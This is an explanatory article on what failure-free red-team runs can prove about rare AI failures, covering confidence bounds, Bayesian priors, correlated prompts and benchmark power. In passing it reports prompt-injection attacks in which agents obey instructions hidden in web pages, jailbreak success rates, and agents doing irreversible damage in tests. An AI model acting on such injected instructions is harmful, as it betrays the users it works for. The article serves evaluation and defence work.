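# What failure-free red-team tests can show about rare AI failures when no failure rate is ruled out in advance

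## What is a clean red-team result asked to prove?

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults before anyone else does. Attacks on an AI system may come from people, other AI models or stored collections of hostile prompts, and the result is usually a count of attempts and successes. Sometimes the testers observe no successes. Such a clean run is better news than a run with failures, but it consists of a finite number of tests, and the failures that worry people most may be very rare. How much it should reassure anyone about rare failures is a question of probability, and the answer depends on both the number of tests and what the assessor believed about the system beforehand.

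In July 2026, Anthropic reported a clean prompt-injection test in the system card for Claude Opus 5, the document that describes the model's abilities and risks. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a web page or email, and an AI agent that reads it while working for a user follows it as though the user had typed it. Anthropic assembled 129 browser environments that were not used in the model's training, selected them so that the model would always see the attack, and allowed ten attempts in each. A program inside each environment checked whether the attack had worked. No attack succeeded, with or without extended thinking, when the model ran with auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, which flags suspicious incoming content and blocks dangerous actions. At ten attempts per environment, that is 1,290 attempts in each configuration without a failure.

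The zero is a result for the model and its safeguards together. When Anthropic ran the model without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 environments with thinking and in 15 without thinking. The margin over the older Claude Opus 4.8 is also narrow. With auto mode on, one of 1,290 attempts against that model succeeded (0.08%) in each configuration.

Records like this are turning up partly because some tests have become too easy for the newest models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which announces an automated red-teaming model, states that the company's latest models have already saturated the commonly used robustness tests. Anthropic has retired one attack benchmark because its models had scored at or near the top for several releases. But zeros are still far from universal. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the red-teaming firm Gray Swan, lists a 1.4%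 chance that one attempt breaks the chemical-weapons safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and a 5.7% chance for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon (both November 2026). VentureBeat reports that in an earlier challenge by Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, 1.8 million attacks broke all 22 models.

### Three claims from one record

Someone who cites the 1,290 attempts may be making one of three very different claims: that the testers found no failure, that the failure rate is below some tolerance, or that the system is safe to deploy.

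Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, make much the same distinctions with a medical example. In a hypothetical trial, 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% of those on standard care. The statement that 65 is more than 40 is a descriptive one about those patients. The claim that the treatment would also help patients outside the trial is inferential. The claim that the treatment is superior is evaluative, and depends on side effects and cost as well as survival. The paper is about comparing attack success rates rather than clean runs, but the same distinctions apply to both.

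"The testers found no failure" describes 1,290 past events, so sound scoring is enough to settle whether it is true. It can be false if the checker missed something. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge that scores each response from the criterion it stands in for, and they note that the stand-in is often highly imperfect. For example, a program that looks for a completed bank transfer will overlook a transfer that the agent scheduled for the next day.

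The claim "the failure rate is below a tolerance" covers attempts that nobody has made yet. It also requires a value for the tolerance, ε, which is the highest failure rate the claim allows, and finding no failures in a test does not supply that value. When it launched the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic wrote that a 1% attack success rate against browser agents is still a meaningful risk. An assessor might accept a rate of 1 in 1,000 for an agent that books restaurants, but perhaps not even 1 in a million for one that can empty a bank account.

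"The system is safe to deploy" is a judgement about what people should do. It depends on how bad a failure would be, whether anyone could catch it in time, what the system is good for, and how else it might fail. For example, the clean browser record doesn't show how often Opus 5 refuses malicious coding requests. When Anthropic ran a set of 61 such requests ten times each, without the additional safeguards that users may meet in deployment, Opus 5 refused only 89% of the time. An organisation can set out the full reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In a very small safety case, the organisation might argue that an agent sorts customer emails, that a leak is tolerable at most once in 100,000 emails, and that certain tests, access limits and monitoring together keep leaks below that rate. A clean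 red-team run would be one piece of evidence for that argument.

People easily mistake one of these claims for another. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, a news report on the 129 environments, includes "may" in its headline and limits the near-immunity to Anthropic's own software. But "solved" implies that the problem is over, and the main evidence is a finite number of failed attacks with the safeguards on. VentureBeat wrote of "complete resistance" after 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 failed in a computer-use test. The same article reports a 63.0% attack success rate after 100 attempts on that model in coding environments.

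A developer can also report what its search found separately from how risky it judges the model to be. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, and separately raised its overall judgement of risk from very low to low. The two are consistent, since a developer can find nothing and still become more worried, for instance because the model has become more capable.

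### Failure rates and independent tests

The failure rate, θ, is the probability that one use of the system, drawn from a stated distribution of uses, produces a given failure. If an agent leaks private data in 3 of every 1,000 sessions in the long run, θ for leaks is 0.003.

The failure rate θ has a definite value only for a stated distribution of uses. It can change a great deal with the kind of use, even for one model and one topic. Opus 5 declined all 300 of Anthropic's harmful election requests when each came as a single message, but it responded appropriately only 91% of the time in 120 conversations where simulated users escalated their demands over several turns. The gap was wider for Claude Opus 4.6. According to VentureBeat, it withstood all 200 attempts in a coding environment, but in a graphical interface without safeguards, attackers had a 78.6% chance of succeeding at least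 once in 200 attempts.

Tests are independent when, for a given θ, the outcome of one does not change the chance of failure in the next. A thousand prompts picked at random from a large service's traffic come close to meeting this condition. Sending one prompt a thousand times does not, because a model will often handle the same prompt in much the same way, so the tester learns little beyond how the model handles that prompt.

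Repeated attempts inside one environment fall somewhere in between, and Anthropic's figures give a rough idea where. Without safeguards and with thinking on, 3.7% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. If those successes had fallen independently, about 40 of the 129 environments would have shown at least one break in ten attempts. The actual number was 11. A few environments gave way again and again, and most never did. So 1,290 attempts in 129 environments probably carry less information than attempts in 1,290 different environments would, and a cautious reader might count n as closer to 129. (Anthropic also chose the environments deliberately, which is another departure from random sampling.)

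### Bayes' rule with two candidate rates

Suppose an assessor thinks the failure rate is either 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000, and considers the two equally likely. These probabilities, assigned before the tests, are the assessor's prior. A red team then runs ten independent tests and observes no failures.

Each test passes with probability 1 − θ, so all ten pass with probability (1 − θ)¹⁰. To apply Bayes' rule, the assessor multiplies the prior probability of each rate by the probability of the observed result at that rate, then rescales the products to add up to one. This gives the posterior, the probabilities held after the tests.

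| Failure rate θ | Prior | Chance of ten clean tests | Product | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 0.50 | 0.349 | 0.174 | 0.26 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.990 | 0.495 | 0.74 |

Ten tests without a failure raise the probability of the lower rate from 50% to 74%. A system that fails 1 time in 10 would pass all ten tests only about a third of the time, so the result is evidence against that rate but doesn't rule it out.

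Ten clean tests shift the probabilities this much only because one of the candidate rates is high. If the candidates were instead 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, again at even odds, a clean run of ten would be nearly certain under either rate (0.990 and 0.99999), and would raise the probability of the lower rate only from 50% to 50.2%. The result also depends on the starting probabilities. If the assessor in the table had begun with 90% on the rate of 1 in 1,000, the same ten tests would have raised that to 96%, but most of that confidence would have been there before testing.

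### Priors that rule nothing out

Nobody really believes that a system must fail either 1 time in 10 or 1 time in 1,000, and an assessor who reasons as if it must can go badly wrong. Suppose the red team runs 1,000 tests and sees 300 failures, which suggests a rate of about 3 in 10. The assessor gave that rate a prior probability of zero, and because Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior, it stays at zero whatever the tests show. The assessor ends up almost certain that the rate is 1 in 10, even though that rate would produce only about 100 failures on average.

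An assessor uses a density to spread belief over all the rates from 0 to 1. A density is a curve, and the area under it between any two rates is the probability that θ lies between them. The simplest density is a flat line at height 1, which puts probability 0.01 on the rates from 0 to 0.01 and the same on the rates from 0.50 to 0.51. Any single rate, such as exactly 0.01, has probability zero because a single point has no width, so there is no area above it.

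A prior has full support when it gives every interval of failure rates, however narrow, a positive probability. The flat prior has full support, but a prior that stops at 0.05 doesn't, because it gives higher rates no probability. A prior with full support can still express a strong opinion. For example, an assessor can put 99% of the probability on rates below 1 in 1,000 and spread the last 1% over all higher rates.

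The prior should not exclude any failure rate, partly because a wrong exclusion is the one kind of mistake that later evidence cannot correct, as in the example of the 300 failures. Excluding rates can also assume the conclusion. If the prior excludes every rate above ε, then θ ≤ ε is certain before the first test, and testing cannot add support for it. Excluding very low rates would be unfair in the opposite direction, since no number of clean tests could then establish a strict claim.

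Experience with current models doesn't give an obvious cutoff for which failure rates to rule out either. In Anthropic's browser test, without safeguards and with thinking on, attacks succeeded in 0.93% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5, 3.70% against Opus 5, 29.7% against Mythos 5 and 31.5% against Opus 4.8. An analyst who saw only the Sonnet 5 rate and ruled out rates ten times higher for the other models would have been wrong about two of the three.

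An assessor who rules out no failure rate in advance must still say whether the prior may put a point mass at zero, meaning a positive probability that the failure rate θ is exactly 0. For example, an assessor might give 30% to the possibility that the failure cannot happen and spread the other 70% evenly from 0 to 1. A point mass is sometimes justified, as when an agent has no means of sending money and so can't send any, whatever instructions it reads on a web page. It is much harder to justify for a failure that is merely unlikely.

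The flat prior and the prior with the 30% lump at θ = 0 both have full support, but a clean run changes them differently. If θ is exactly zero, a clean run of any length has probability 1, so each clean test raises the probability of the lump. The flat prior gives θ = 0 probability zero, and no number of clean tests can change that. Two assessors can therefore both say they rule out no failure rate, update correctly on the same test record, and still disagree about what it justifies.

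A stricter condition, positive density everywhere, removes the ambiguity. It requires a continuous density that is above zero at every rate from 0 to 1, including both ends, with no lump of probability at any single rate. The flat prior meets this condition, but the prior with the 30% lump does not. A prior with density 2θ also fails, even though it has full support, because its density is zero at θ = 0. It gives all the rates below 1 in 1,000 a combined probability of only one in a million.

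An assessor starts with a prior that gives positive density to every failure rate θ from 0 to 1, and n independent tests then produce no failures. The question is how confident the assessor may then be that θ is no higher than the tolerance ε.

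## What bound does a clean run give without a prior?

Even without a prior, we can calculate how likely a clean run is for any given failure rate θ. As in the earlier example with ten tests, n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. A system that fails 1% of the time would pass all 520 tests only about once in 186 tries. One that fails 0.1% of the time would pass them all 59% of the time, so 520 clean tests are hardly any evidence against that rate.

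The exact 95% upper confidence bound is the failure rate θ at which a clean run of n tests would have a 5% chance of occurring. Solving (1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05 gives θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). At any higher failure rate, the chance of a clean run would be less than 5%.

When θ is small, the bound is close to 3/n, which is easy to work out in one's head. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − θ) = ln 0.05, where ln(1 − θ) is close to −θ and ln 0.05 is about −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" for doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero. They give the rule for more than 30 patients, and at 30 it is already close (10%, against an exact bound of 9.5%).

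For 520 clean tests, the exact bound is 0.574%, or 1 in 174, and the rule of three gives 0.577%. For 10,000 clean tests, the exact bound is 1 in 3,339 and the rule gives 1 in 3,333. Solving the same equation for n shows that the number of clean tests needed to bring the bound down to a tolerance ε is ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε), rounded up.

| Tolerance ε | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence | Time for the 95% run at one test a second |
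| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 8 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 | 35 days |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more tests, but lowering the tolerated failure rate by a factor of 100 takes 100 times as many.

The bound requires no assumptions about how the model works, because estimates from independent random samples are valid whatever the model's structure (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026, *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*). But such estimates concern an average over inputs, and a model can concentrate all its errors on a few inputs that the test missed. Wu and colleagues prove that, for some rich classes of model, a tester who sees only inputs and outputs needs at least on the order of N/M queries to reliably tell a perfect model from one with M bad inputs among N possible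 ones. With a billion possible inputs and a thousand bad ones, that means about a million queries. If every input is equally likely, the failure rate is one in a million, and the rule of three requires a number of queries on a similar scale.

### What the 95% refers to

The 95% describes the procedure, not the probability that a particular system's failure rate lies below its bound. If many teams compute their bounds this way (with the matching formula for runs that do contain failures), at least 95% of those bounds will lie above the true rates. Decision Science News, a blog, illustrates this with simulated bounds for true rates of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003. This guarantee covers all runs together, so it doesn't imply that 95% of the systems with clean runs have failure rates below their bounds.

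Suppose a developer has 1,000 models, of which 990 fail 1.1% of the time and ten fail 0.01% of the time. The developer runs 299 tests on each. About 36 of the 990 worse models will get through without a failure, and so will nearly all of the ten better ones. Each of these 46 or so models gets a 95% upper bound of 1%, yet nearly 80% of them have a failure rate above 1%. The method still meets its 95% guarantee, because the bound is too low for only about 36 of the 1,000 models, but all of those 36 are among the clean runs. If most of the developer's models had been the better kind, a clean run would have justified more than 95% confidence that a model's failure rate was below 1%. Turning the bound into a probability therefore requires a prior, which here is an assumption about the mix of models before testing.

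The bound is also a poor estimate of the rate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, a critique of the rule of three, warns that the rule's pessimism compounds when people combine several such bounds. For example, suppose a red team checks 299 sessions for ten kinds of failure and sees none. Each kind has an upper bound of 1%, and adding the ten gives 10%. But none of the 299 sessions had a failure of any of the ten kinds, so the bound on all ten together is also 1%.

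Finally, the guarantee depends on when the team decides to stop. Ray and Thakkar (2026) note in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* that two common formulas for confidence intervals, the Hoeffding and Wilson bounds, are valid only at a fixed sample size, and they build their own method on intervals that stay valid whenever testing stops. The exact bound for a clean run can be abused in a similar way. A system with a 1% failure rate has a 5% chance of passing all 299 tests in a batch. If a team runs 20 such batches, it has a 64% chance of getting at least one clean batch, and if it publishes only that one, the bound is invalid even though every published test passed.

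### Moving the odds between two rates

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares two candidate failure rates to measure how far a clean run should move someone's opinion, which a confidence bound doesn't do. The comparison is much like the one facing the assessor who had to choose between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000. The paper is a preprint by a single author at the research lab of APIsec, a security company. Its mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and readers can check it with a calculator.

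The worrying rate is p and the acceptable rate is rp, where r is between 0 and 1. Kaur mostly uses r = 0.5 because, by Kaur's account, halving the harm rate is the most common improvement claimed in safety reports. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result at the worrying rate divided by its probability at the acceptable rate. For a clean run of n tests, this ratio is [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ. Multiplying the prior odds by the ratio gives the posterior odds.

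With 520 tests, p = 1% and r = 0.5, the ratio is 0.073, so an assessor who started at even odds would end up 93% sure of the lower rate. With p = 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77 and the same assessor would be only 56% sure. As p falls further, the ratio approaches 1, which would mean the clean run provides no evidence. Bringing the ratio down to a chosen value τ takes about −ln τ / [p(1 − r)] clean tests. Halving the odds on a worrying rate of 1% takes 138 tests, and cutting them tenfold takes 458. For a worrying rate of 1 in 10,000, it takes 13,862 and 46,049.

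Kaur bases τ on the stakes. If deploying an unsafe system would be L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the prior odds on the worrying rate are O, the evidence is strong enough to deploy once the ratio reaches 1/(L × O). A regulator who starts at even odds and considers an unsafe deployment 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs a ratio of 0.01. Reaching it takes 915 clean tests when the worrying rate is 1%, and 92,097 when it is 1 in 10,000.

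Solving the formula for the worrying rate gives Kaur's boundary. If at most N independent tests are feasible, no benchmark can move the odds by the chosen factor when the worrying rate is below about −ln τ / [N(1 − r)]. Kaur takes N to be 100,000, which puts the boundary for halving the odds at about 1.4 in 100,000. This limit on N is a judgement about budgets, and a lab that could afford ten million independent tests would lower the boundary a hundredfold. Changing the alternative to the worrying rate helps much less, because even a perfect system (r = 0) only halves the boundary.

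The boundary also depends on what the judge counts as a failure. A stricter judge that flags borderline answers will produce a higher failure rate, which can bring a category of harm back into the range where tests are informative. Kaur argues that, for a fixed budget, more sensitive detection is the only way to cross the boundary. But the clean run then supports a claim about borderline answers, and someone still has to connect those to the severe failure.

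Kaur also asks when a clean run is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. One failure in n tests has a likelihood ratio of (1/r) × [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ⁻¹. For 520 tests and r = 0.5, the clean run moves the odds further when p is above roughly 1 in 750, and the single failure does when p is below that. At 100,000 tests, the threshold drops to about 7 in a million.

This result is easy to overstate, because a clean run of 520 tests outweighs a single failure that points the other way only when the worrying rate p is between about 1 in 750 and 1 in 375. Kaur's introduction illustrates the result with a worrying rate of 1%, where the clean run carries 1.4 times the evidence of one failure. At that rate, however, both outcomes favour the lower rate. We would expect about five failures in 520 tests at the worrying rate and about two and a half at the acceptable rate, so seeing only one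 is also evidence for the acceptable rate. Kaur notes this change in which rate a single failure favours, which happens at twice the crossing rate.

Comparing two fixed rates also differs from holding a prior over all rates, because the comparison can't show that both rates are wrong. Suppose the two candidates are 1 in a million and half that, and one of 520 tests fails. By Kaur's formula, the failure only doubles the odds on the higher rate. But even at that rate, only about one in 1,900 runs of 520 tests would include a failure, so any sensible assessor would conclude that both candidates were far too low. The formulas are a good guide to how little a clean run can distinguish between two low rates, but they don't give the probability that the rate is low.

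### The audit of eight benchmarks

Kaur applies this arithmetic to eight widely used evaluation suites. A model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would still show no failures 59.4% of the time on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and 73.1% of the time on the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT. Keeping that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, but the largest suite has only 2,100. At a harm rate of 1%, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many.

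The test suites do worse at showing that one model is safer than another. If one model's harm rate is 1% and another's is 0.5%, the chance of detecting the difference ranges from 14.9% with the smallest suite to 59.3% with the largest. An 80% chance would take about 3,679 prompts per model. Kaur treats the two sets of results as separate samples. Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals* recommends comparing two models question by question, which removes the noise from differences in difficulty, so a well-designed comparison might need fewer prompts.

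Kaur's audit assumes the same harm rates for every suite, so the suites differ in the calculation only in their number of prompts. Two of them don't measure harmful answers directly. XSTest checks whether a model refuses safe requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

### Concluding that a capability is absent

A developer who wants to claim that a model cannot do something dangerous faces a similar problem, except that the "failure" is now a successful attempt at a dangerous task. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) treats this as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator sets a threshold for the success rate, runs n independent trials, and counts the successes. The evaluator then concludes that the true rate is below the threshold only if so few successes would be improbable at the threshold. The paper applies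 its tests to published data and finds that several widely cited evaluations had too little statistical power to support the policy claims attached to them.

With a threshold of 1%, the smallest such test is 299 trials with no successes. A model with a true rate of 0.1%, well under the threshold, would still fail to qualify about a quarter of the time because it produced at least one success. An evaluator who allows one success needs 473 trials, and the same model would then qualify 92% of the time.

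Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a sequential version, in which the evaluator updates the likelihood ratio between a worrying rate and an acceptable one after each trial. Testing stops as soon as the ratio crosses an upper or lower threshold. They report that this cuts the average number of trials by up to 40% when the model lacks the capability, without weakening the guarantees.

Even with that saving, a clean run needs at least 299 trials. A model at exactly the 1% threshold has more than a 5% chance of producing no successes in any shorter run, so a test that declared the capability absent sooner would exceed its error limit. A sequential test can save some of the extra trials that a larger fixed design, like the one with 473, includes in case a success occurs.

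Less careful stopping rules can end an evaluation too early when events are rare. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a software package that ends an evaluation once the estimate has settled, which happens very quickly if no events occur. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, the package treats its uncertainty as five times wider than calculated, so the evaluation runs longer.

Testing for many capabilities at once raises the price again, because each test is another chance to declare something absent by mistake. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi give two corrections. The simpler one, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error by the number of capabilities. For ten capabilities and an overall error of 5%, each gets 0.5%, and each then needs 528 clean trials instead of 299. (The other, due to Simes, takes the ranking of the results into account.)

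### Related prompts and the effective number of tests

All these numbers assume independent tests, but benchmark prompts are rarely independent. Benchmark designers write them from templates and then paraphrase them, so a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the next. Survey statisticians correct for this with the effective sample size, n/[1 + (m − 1)ρ], where n is the total number of prompts, m is the average number in a family (prompts from the same template), and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. The effective sample size is n when ρ is 0 and falls to the number of families when ρ is 1, because all the prompts in a family then pass or fail together.

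Suppose 520 prompts come in families of ten, with a modest ρ of 0.1. The divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the 520 prompts give about as much evidence as 274 independent ones. A clean run then gives a bound of roughly 1.1% instead of 0.57%. Kaur cautions that using the effective number in the formulas for independent tests is only a rough approximation, and that a proper analysis would model the correlation directly. In either analysis, clustering makes a clean run more likely at any given failure rate, and so weaker as evidence.

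The correction is much larger for the 1,290 clean browser attempts against Claude Opus 5, which were made in 129 environments, ten in each. With safeguards off, all the successful attacks were in 11 of those environments. If those 11 were equally easy to break, ρ would be about 0.42, and the 1,290 attempts would be equivalent to about 270 independent ones. If they were unequal, ρ would be higher and the effective number would be lower, but at least 129. The rule of three then gives a bound between 1.1% and 2.3%, compared with 0.23% if all 1,290 attempts were independent. This calculation is rough because the correlation might be different with the safeguards on.

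Repeating a prompt still has some value, because a model's answers to the same prompt often vary randomly. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) tested AI agents on 20 tasks where they could do irreversible damage. The most capable model did damage on only one task, and a single run of that task missed the problem 84% of the time. Twenty runs would catch it about 97% of the time. But *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports diminishing returns after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt. By then the tester knows how the model handles that prompt, and more repeats provide no information about untested prompts.

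A report therefore has to make clear what it is counting. According to Kaur, the 2023 model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 stated that on four of 328 held-out prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. Users receive responses, so the rate per response matters more to them, and it could be anywhere from 0.24%, if each of the four prompts drew one harmful response, to 1.2%, if all five responses to each were harmful. A clean run would be ambiguous in the same way, since zero failures would give a bound of about 0.9% on 328 prompts and 0.18% on 1,640 independent responses.

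## What follows if every failure rate has positive prior density?

An assessor who uses a prior over all rates from 0 to 1 can calculate the probability that the failure rate θ is at most ε. Neither the upper confidence bound nor Kaur's comparison of two rates provides this probability.

The calculation works like the earlier table with two candidate rates, with a curve in place of the two rows. Write π(θ) for the prior density. The assessor multiplies the height of the curve at each θ by (1 − θ)ⁿ, the chance of a clean run at that rate, then rescales the curve so that the area under it is 1 again:

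posterior density at θ = (1 − θ)ⁿ π(θ) / Zₙ, where Zₙ = ∫₀¹ (1 − t)ⁿ π(t) dt

Zₙ is the probability the assessor would have given, before testing, to a clean run of n tests. The posterior probability that θ ≤ ε is the area under the posterior density between 0 and ε. Software engineers have long used such calculations. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) introduced formulas that combine random test results with prior assumptions about the failure probability. Five results about clean runs follow from Bayes' rule and a little calculus.

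The flat prior makes a good running example because everything has a simple formula. With π(θ) = 1, Zₙ is 1/(n + 1), the posterior density is (n + 1)(1 − θ)ⁿ, and the posterior probability that θ ≤ ε is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ⁺¹. For a clean run of 10,000 tests, this gives:

| Tolerance ε | Probability that θ ≤ ε before the tests | Probability after 10,000 clean tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.995% |
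| 3 in 10,000 | 0.03% | 95.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 63.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1.0% |

From the same record, the assessor is 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 3 in 10,000 and 1% confident that it is at most one in a million.

The 95% figure almost exactly matches the rule of three. Under a flat prior, n clean tests give the same confidence as n + 1 clean tests in the calculation without a prior. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) note the same difference of one in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, where they work out how many miles self-driving cars would have to cover without a fatality. In one of their cases, the calculation without a prior gives 275 million miles, and a flat prior reduces that by one mile.

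### No rate drops out, and zero never becomes probable

For any failure rate θ below 1, the factor (1 − θ)ⁿ is positive, however large n is. The prior density is also positive, so the posterior density at θ is positive, and so is the posterior probability of any interval of rates. Under the flat prior, even a failure rate of 50% still has positive density after 10,000 tests without a failure, although that density has more than 3,000 zeros after the decimal point. Failure-free tests rule out only θ = 1, because a system that always fails can't pass any test.

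A density gives θ = 0 a prior probability of zero. After a clean run, that probability is still zero because updating only divides it by Zₙ, even though the density at θ = 0 rises from 1 to 10,001 in the example.

Costa (2025), in *From Hume to Jaynes*, retells this old puzzle about induction through Laplace's sunrise problem, in which someone with a flat prior on the frequency of sunrises has seen the sun rise n times in a row. As n grows, the probability of another sunrise tomorrow approaches 1, but the probability that the sun will rise forever stays at zero. Costa's explanation is that the prior's range excludes a frequency of exactly 1. Including it would not help, because a flat prior gives any single point zero probability.

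Even a prior density that goes to infinity at zero gives a failure rate of exactly zero no probability. Singpurwalla and Lai (2020), in *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation*, write of "probability mass" at the ends of some densities of this kind. That wording is loose, because a prior gives an endpoint positive probability only if it includes a point mass there.

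The argument that no rate is ruled out relies on the prior density being positive at every rate. Full support is enough to show that no interval of rates is ruled out. The argument about θ = 0 requires only that the prior has no point mass there. So a developer who starts with a density can't conclude from a failure-free run of any length that the model never leaks data. The developer can still become nearly certain that leaks occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 sessions, as the first row of the table shows.

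### Enough clean tests can support any tolerance above zero

Testing can still support a low failure rate. If the prior and the tolerance ε stay fixed, the posterior probability that the failure rate θ is above ε approaches zero as the clean run gets longer.

To prove it, compare the rates above ε with the rates no higher than ε/2:

- A system with a rate above ε passes all n tests with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. Before rescaling, the area over all those rates is therefore at most (1 − ε)ⁿ.
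- A system with a rate of ε/2 or less passes with probability at least (1 − ε/2)ⁿ. If the prior gives those rates a total probability of q, the area over them is at least q(1 − ε/2)ⁿ, and Zₙ is at least that large too.

Dividing the first area by Zₙ gives

P(θ > ε after a clean run) ≤ [(1 − ε)/(1 − ε/2)]ⁿ / q

The fraction in square brackets is less than 1, so its nth power shrinks towards zero as n grows, while q does not change. This nth power is the likelihood ratio that Kaur uses for a worrying rate of ε and an acceptable rate half as high. The proof only requires the prior to give some probability to rates of ε/2 or less, which full support guarantees. It does not use a density or continuity.

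The inequality is crude. For a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 and a flat prior, it guarantees 95% confidence after about 258,000 clean tests, whereas the exact formula requires 29,955. But it shows how little an assessor's initial scepticism matters in the long run. If an assessor gives rates below 1 in 20,000 a prior probability of one in a million, the inequality guarantees 95% confidence in a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 after about 336,000 clean tests. If the prior probability is one in a trillion, the number rises to about 612,000. The number of tests less than doubles when the prior probability is a million times smaller, because it grows with the logarithm of 1/q.

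Much more general theorems about Bayesian learning don't always cover a flawless system, which is the case of interest here. Freedman, in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case*, describes a 1949 theorem by Joseph Doob. Loosely, it states that if the data can reveal the true value at all, Bayesian estimates will approach it, except for a set of true values to which the prior gives probability zero. Under a density, θ = 0 has prior probability zero, so Doob's theorem doesn't guarantee that an assessor testing a flawless system will learn that its failure rate is tiny. The inequality above does guarantee this, because it applies to every clean run, whatever the true rate.

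### Tolerances far below 1/n

The inequality sets no limit on how long the run must be, but a run of a given length n can support only so much. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density at each rate by (1 − θ)ⁿ/Zₙ, which is never more than 1/Zₙ. A clean run can therefore raise the probability of any set of rates by a factor of at most 1/Zₙ, which is larger when the assessor thought a clean run less probable. Under the flat prior, a clean run of 10,000 tests had a probability of 1 in 10,001, so it can multiply a probability by at most 10,001. The assessor began with a probability of one in a million that θ ≤ 10⁻⁶, and the clean run raises it about ten thousand times, to only about 1%.

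For a general prior, suppose the density lies between m and M at every rate, with m above zero. The factor (1 − θ)ⁿ is at most 1, so the area between 0 and ε before rescaling is at most Mε. The density is at least m, so Zₙ is at least m/(n + 1). Dividing one by the other gives

P(θ ≤ ε after a clean run) ≤ (M/m)(n + 1)ε

If the highest prior density is ten times the lowest, 10,000 clean tests give at most about 10% confidence that the failure rate is at or below one in a million, and at most 0.01% confidence that it is at or below one in a billion. These bounds are only upper limits, so when a bound exceeds 100%, high confidence is possible but not established.

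If the prior density is continuous and positive at every failure rate from 0 to 1, suitable bounds m and M always exist, because a continuous function on a closed interval has a minimum and a maximum. The proof doesn't need continuity, but it does need both bounds. The upper bound M keeps the density from concentrating near zero. The lower bound m is needed because the prior could otherwise put so little probability on low rates above ε that a failure-free run would be very unlikely unless θ ≤ ε.

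One objection is that M/m may be enormous for a reasonable prior. The assessor mentioned earlier puts 99% of the probability on rates below 1 in 1,000 and spreads the last 1% over all higher rates. If the density is flat within each range, it is nearly 100,000 times higher in the lower range than in the upper one, and the formula gives a useless ceiling of far more than 100%.

The argument about surprise still applies. This assessor gave a clean run of 10,000 tests a probability of about 9.9%, so the run can multiply any probability by at most about 10. The prior probability of θ ≤ 10⁻⁶ was about 0.1%, and the posterior probability is again about 1%. Strong prior confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 does not make the assessor more confident after the run that it is below one in a million, because this prior is as flat as the other prior over the rates that remain plausible after 10,000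 clean tests.

*Bayesian Posteriors For Arbitrarily Rare Events* (Fudenberg, He and Imhof, 2016) proves a related theorem about estimating rare rates rather than bounding them. It covers priors whose density behaves like a power of θ near zero, including the flat prior. For these priors, the Bayesian estimate is very likely to be close to the true rate, in percentage terms, once the expected number of observed events, nθ, exceeds a constant that depends on the prior but not on the rate. The paper also shows that no weaker condition on the number of tests is enough. A clean run usually means that nθ was small, since an expected count of 3 would leave only a 5% chance of seeing no failures, so a clean run can put an upper bound on the failure rate but can't measure it.

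These calculations all assume that the tests are independent, but the two inequalities depend on that assumption very differently. Suppose a team picks one prompt at random and sends it 10,000 times to a model that always handles it the same way. A clean run then has probability 1 − θ, however many times the team repeats the prompt. Under a flat prior, confidence in a rate of at most 3 in 10,000 is 0.06%, rather than the 95% that 10,000 independent clean tests would give. More repetitions won't raise it, so without independence, a long enough clean run no longer guarantees high confidence in a low failure rate.

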